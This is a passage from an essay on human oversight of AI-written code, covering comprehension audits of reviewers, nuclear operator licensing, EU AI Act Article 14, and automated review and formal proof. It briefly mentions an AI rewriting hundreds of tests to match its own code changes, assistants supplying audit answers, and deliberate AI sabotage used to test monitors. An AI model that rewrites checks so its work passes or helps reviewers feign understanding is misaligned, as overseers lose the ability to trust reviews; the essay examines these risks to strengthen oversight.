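That fall may be due to chance. If the 15 per cent comes from 6 passes in 40 tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true pass rate is about 7 to 29 per cent, or 1.4 to 5.8 understood changes an hour. If the earlier 80 per cent came from 32 passes in 40, the interval for that period is 3.3 to 4.5 understood changes an hour, which lies entirely inside the later one. An organisation would need about 430 tests in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of this size.

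The same 80 tests do show that engineers now approve about 17 changes an hour that they don't understand (range 14.2 to 18.6), up from about 1 (range 0.5 to 1.7). This increase is far too large to be chance, and it matters more for safety because nobody who understood those changes has checked them. An organisation should therefore report both numbers.

The comparison is fair only if the tests are equally hard in both periods and follow the same rules about seeing the code. The changes must also be similar in size. If engineers start splitting their work into smaller changes, they will understand more changes per hour without understanding any more code. Separate figures for large and small changes would show this.

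An organisation should set the level of understanding it requires by the type of item, rather than maximise the number of items that reviewers understand. For changes to payment code, the pass rate should be close to 100 per cent, even if review is slow. Nobody needs to understand every spelling correction in a help page.

### Passing without understanding

When a release depends on a test, people have a reason to pass it whether or not they understand the work, most obviously by cramming. A team that studies hard before the meeting may come to understand its contribution, which makes that contribution safer. But its result is then no evidence of how well people understand the unaudited contributions, which the sample is meant to represent. Giving teams short notice limits cramming, as does asking about decisions for which records from the time exist.

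Teams can also rehearse answers to likely questions. Auditors can counter this by asking to see the code or changing the conditions, as they did in the harness case. They should also check who attends, because the company suggests the participants and might send its most articulate people. The proposal lets auditors turn away people who had no part in the work and call in those who did.

Using AI to answer is harder to prevent. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used it against the rules, even though they had much less at stake. Auditors may fail answers they suspect were produced with AI, but this requires a good record of the meeting and a fair appeal. Allowing team members to use AI to find code is another weakness. If one of them asks an assistant where the harness excludes unfinished runs, the assistant may reply that the harness doesn't exclude them. An ordinary text search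 would avoid this problem.

An assistant can also prepare reviewers for the test even when nobody cheats. *True understanding comes from passing exams* describes a scheme that rewards an AI when a person who has learned from it answers a randomly chosen question correctly. The scheme fails if the AI has access to the question in advance or supplies the answer. A company that chooses or trains its assistant according to reviewers' test scores has the same problem, so it should keep writing new questions and withhold them from the assistant's developers.

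Auditors may have reasons to let people pass. Managers can press internal auditors not to delay a planned release, and outside auditors may depend on the company for income or access. The best protection is a legal requirement for outside auditors whom the company does not choose. Without one, a review board can look for signs of leniency, such as auditors who often replace meetings with short reports or whose grades differ from their colleagues'. Auditors should also change teams from time to time.

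Bodkin and colleagues want the process to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review. This removes one reason to cheat, but the team still has another because it wants its release to go ahead. Auditors also have to avoid mistaking nerves or imperfect English for ignorance, so under the plan they restate each answer in their own words and ask whether they understood it correctly.

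The prospect of an audit may by itself make reviewers more careful. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which the proposal cites, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

### How nuclear reactor operators qualify

The people who run American nuclear reactors already have to show that they understand how the reactors work. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, applicants must score at least 80 per cent, without rounding up, on a written examination, and may not bring a phone or tablet. They must also carry out tasks in the control room and the plant, and respond to simulated events as part of a crew. A good result in one part does not make up for a failure in another.

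In the practical parts, applicants may use the documents that operators normally have, but they may not search the manuals without limit. They must know certain automatic actions and emergency steps by heart. The examiner can ask follow-up questions about a task, and an applicant who can't answer in a reasonable time may fail the question. This compromise would also work well for code reviewers, who could look up details but would have to know the main risks from memory.

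The rules also separate the applicant's knowledge from other people's help. Operators at work often ask a colleague to check an action before they take it. Applicants can ask the examiner to play this role during the test, but the examiner only acknowledges the proposed action, whether it is right or wrong. In the simulator, a mistake counts against the applicant even if a colleague corrects it. A comprehension audit is more lenient, because a team can pass even if only one member knows the answer. That suits research in which nobody knows everything, but the team may lose the knowledge when that member leaves. For important systems, the proposal gives the remaining staff about two months to recover it.

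Reactor examiners have an easier job in some ways, because they can draw on a catalogue of the knowledge and abilities an operator needs, and the physics of a reactor is well understood. Comprehension auditors have to write new questions for each contribution, about systems that nobody fully understands. A licence also shows general competence, not whether an operator understood a particular alarm. An AI company could regularly examine reviewers' general skills and also audit their understanding of particular pieces of work.

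Nuclear plant companies also share the work of testing with their regulator. They may write and grade the written examination themselves, but they must follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's criteria, and their grades are provisional until the Commission approves them. AI companies could adopt a similar arrangement while outside auditors are scarce.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

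European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not set a test for the people who carry it out. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
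- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The understanding this requires is mostly of the system, and only the duty about interpretation concerns individual outputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

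Neither article says how to establish that an overseer is competent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the need for clear standards of effective oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on providers and neglects other causes of the bias, such as people's work setting. A record of how many planted errors overseers caught would be better evidence of competence than a training certificate.

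These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

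Even then, the rules will cover little of the work that comprehension audits are meant for. Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. For now, an AI company would have to adopt the audits voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither promise covers tests of what the staff understand.

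### Whether people need to understand the work at all

A company whose engineers understand 3 of the 20 changes they approve each hour might conclude that it should replace them with automated checks. An AI reviewer can read every line and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Some researchers already plan to automate AI research without human inspection, though they acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

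Formal proof further strengthens the case for automation. Proof-checking programs such as Lean verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can rely on the result without following the argument. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and published a machine-checked proof. The hypothesis held that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve a standard type of logic problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic announced a refutation by its own AI on the same day. The next morning, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reported the result as settled. Wider human understanding came after the machine-checked proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

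A proof settles only what someone has formally stated. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still have to check the formal statement itself. Szeider did this for the OpenAI proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the printed theorem gives. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

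Szeider also calculated that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So although the hypothesis is false, this algorithm will not speed up any real program. A manager who knew only that a machine had checked the refutation might have expected a speedup.

In Anthropic's case, checking that the formal and printed versions matched also required judgment. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper as stating that AI models compared the two, not a mechanical check. Lean can verify the formal proof but not whether an English sentence means the same thing.

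Proof checkers can also contain bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Lean's two ways of evaluating a piece of text gave contradictory results, which made it possible to "prove" anything. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory fault within about three hours and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. The bug is a reason to follow Lean's guidance on validating proofs, but not to prefer human reading, which misses far more errors.

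Software is harder to cover with proofs than mathematics because a program's purpose is seldom fully stated. For the price function in an earlier section, someone might prove that each returned price comes from an update on the item's latest day. The proof would succeed whether the code used ">" or ">=", although the two treat same-day updates differently. In the fictional harness, someone could prove that the program always promotes the run with the highest score, but the fault is in how it scores unfinished runs.

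Osmani (2026) similarly argues in *Comprehension Debt* that tests are limited because people can't write a test for behaviour they haven't thought of. He adds that a specification detailed enough to settle every case would more or less be the program itself. Tests are an especially poor safeguard when an AI system changes the code and then rewrites hundreds of tests to match, because someone still has to judge whether those tests should have changed.

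This doesn't prove that a person has to read every line of code. An AI reviewer might well have asked what happens to unfinished runs, which the team that built the harness never did. But someone has to decide what the organisation wants to happen, and that person needs to understand the choice. An assistant could list such choices for people to make, which would take them much less time than reading all the code.

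Bodkin and colleagues would continue to require human understanding until a strong safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, shows that AI review is adequate without it. They also point out that the systems that check AI are software too, so people must understand them to rely on them. Asking for such evidence is reasonable, but nobody has shown that human review is adequate either, and many of the experiments described earlier suggest that it often isn't.

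Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and an organisation can apply that standard to both human and automated review. It can plant the same faults in work checked by its automated reviewer, by people alone and by the two together. It can also direct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether its checks detect the sabotage, as Chan and colleagues propose in a paper that Bodkin and colleagues cite.

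If reviewers catch nothing extra in routine changes, the company can stop asking them to read those changes and have them concentrate on specifications, the automated checks and the changes that could do the most damage. It should still audit a few routine changes in depth, because planted faults only cover the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.
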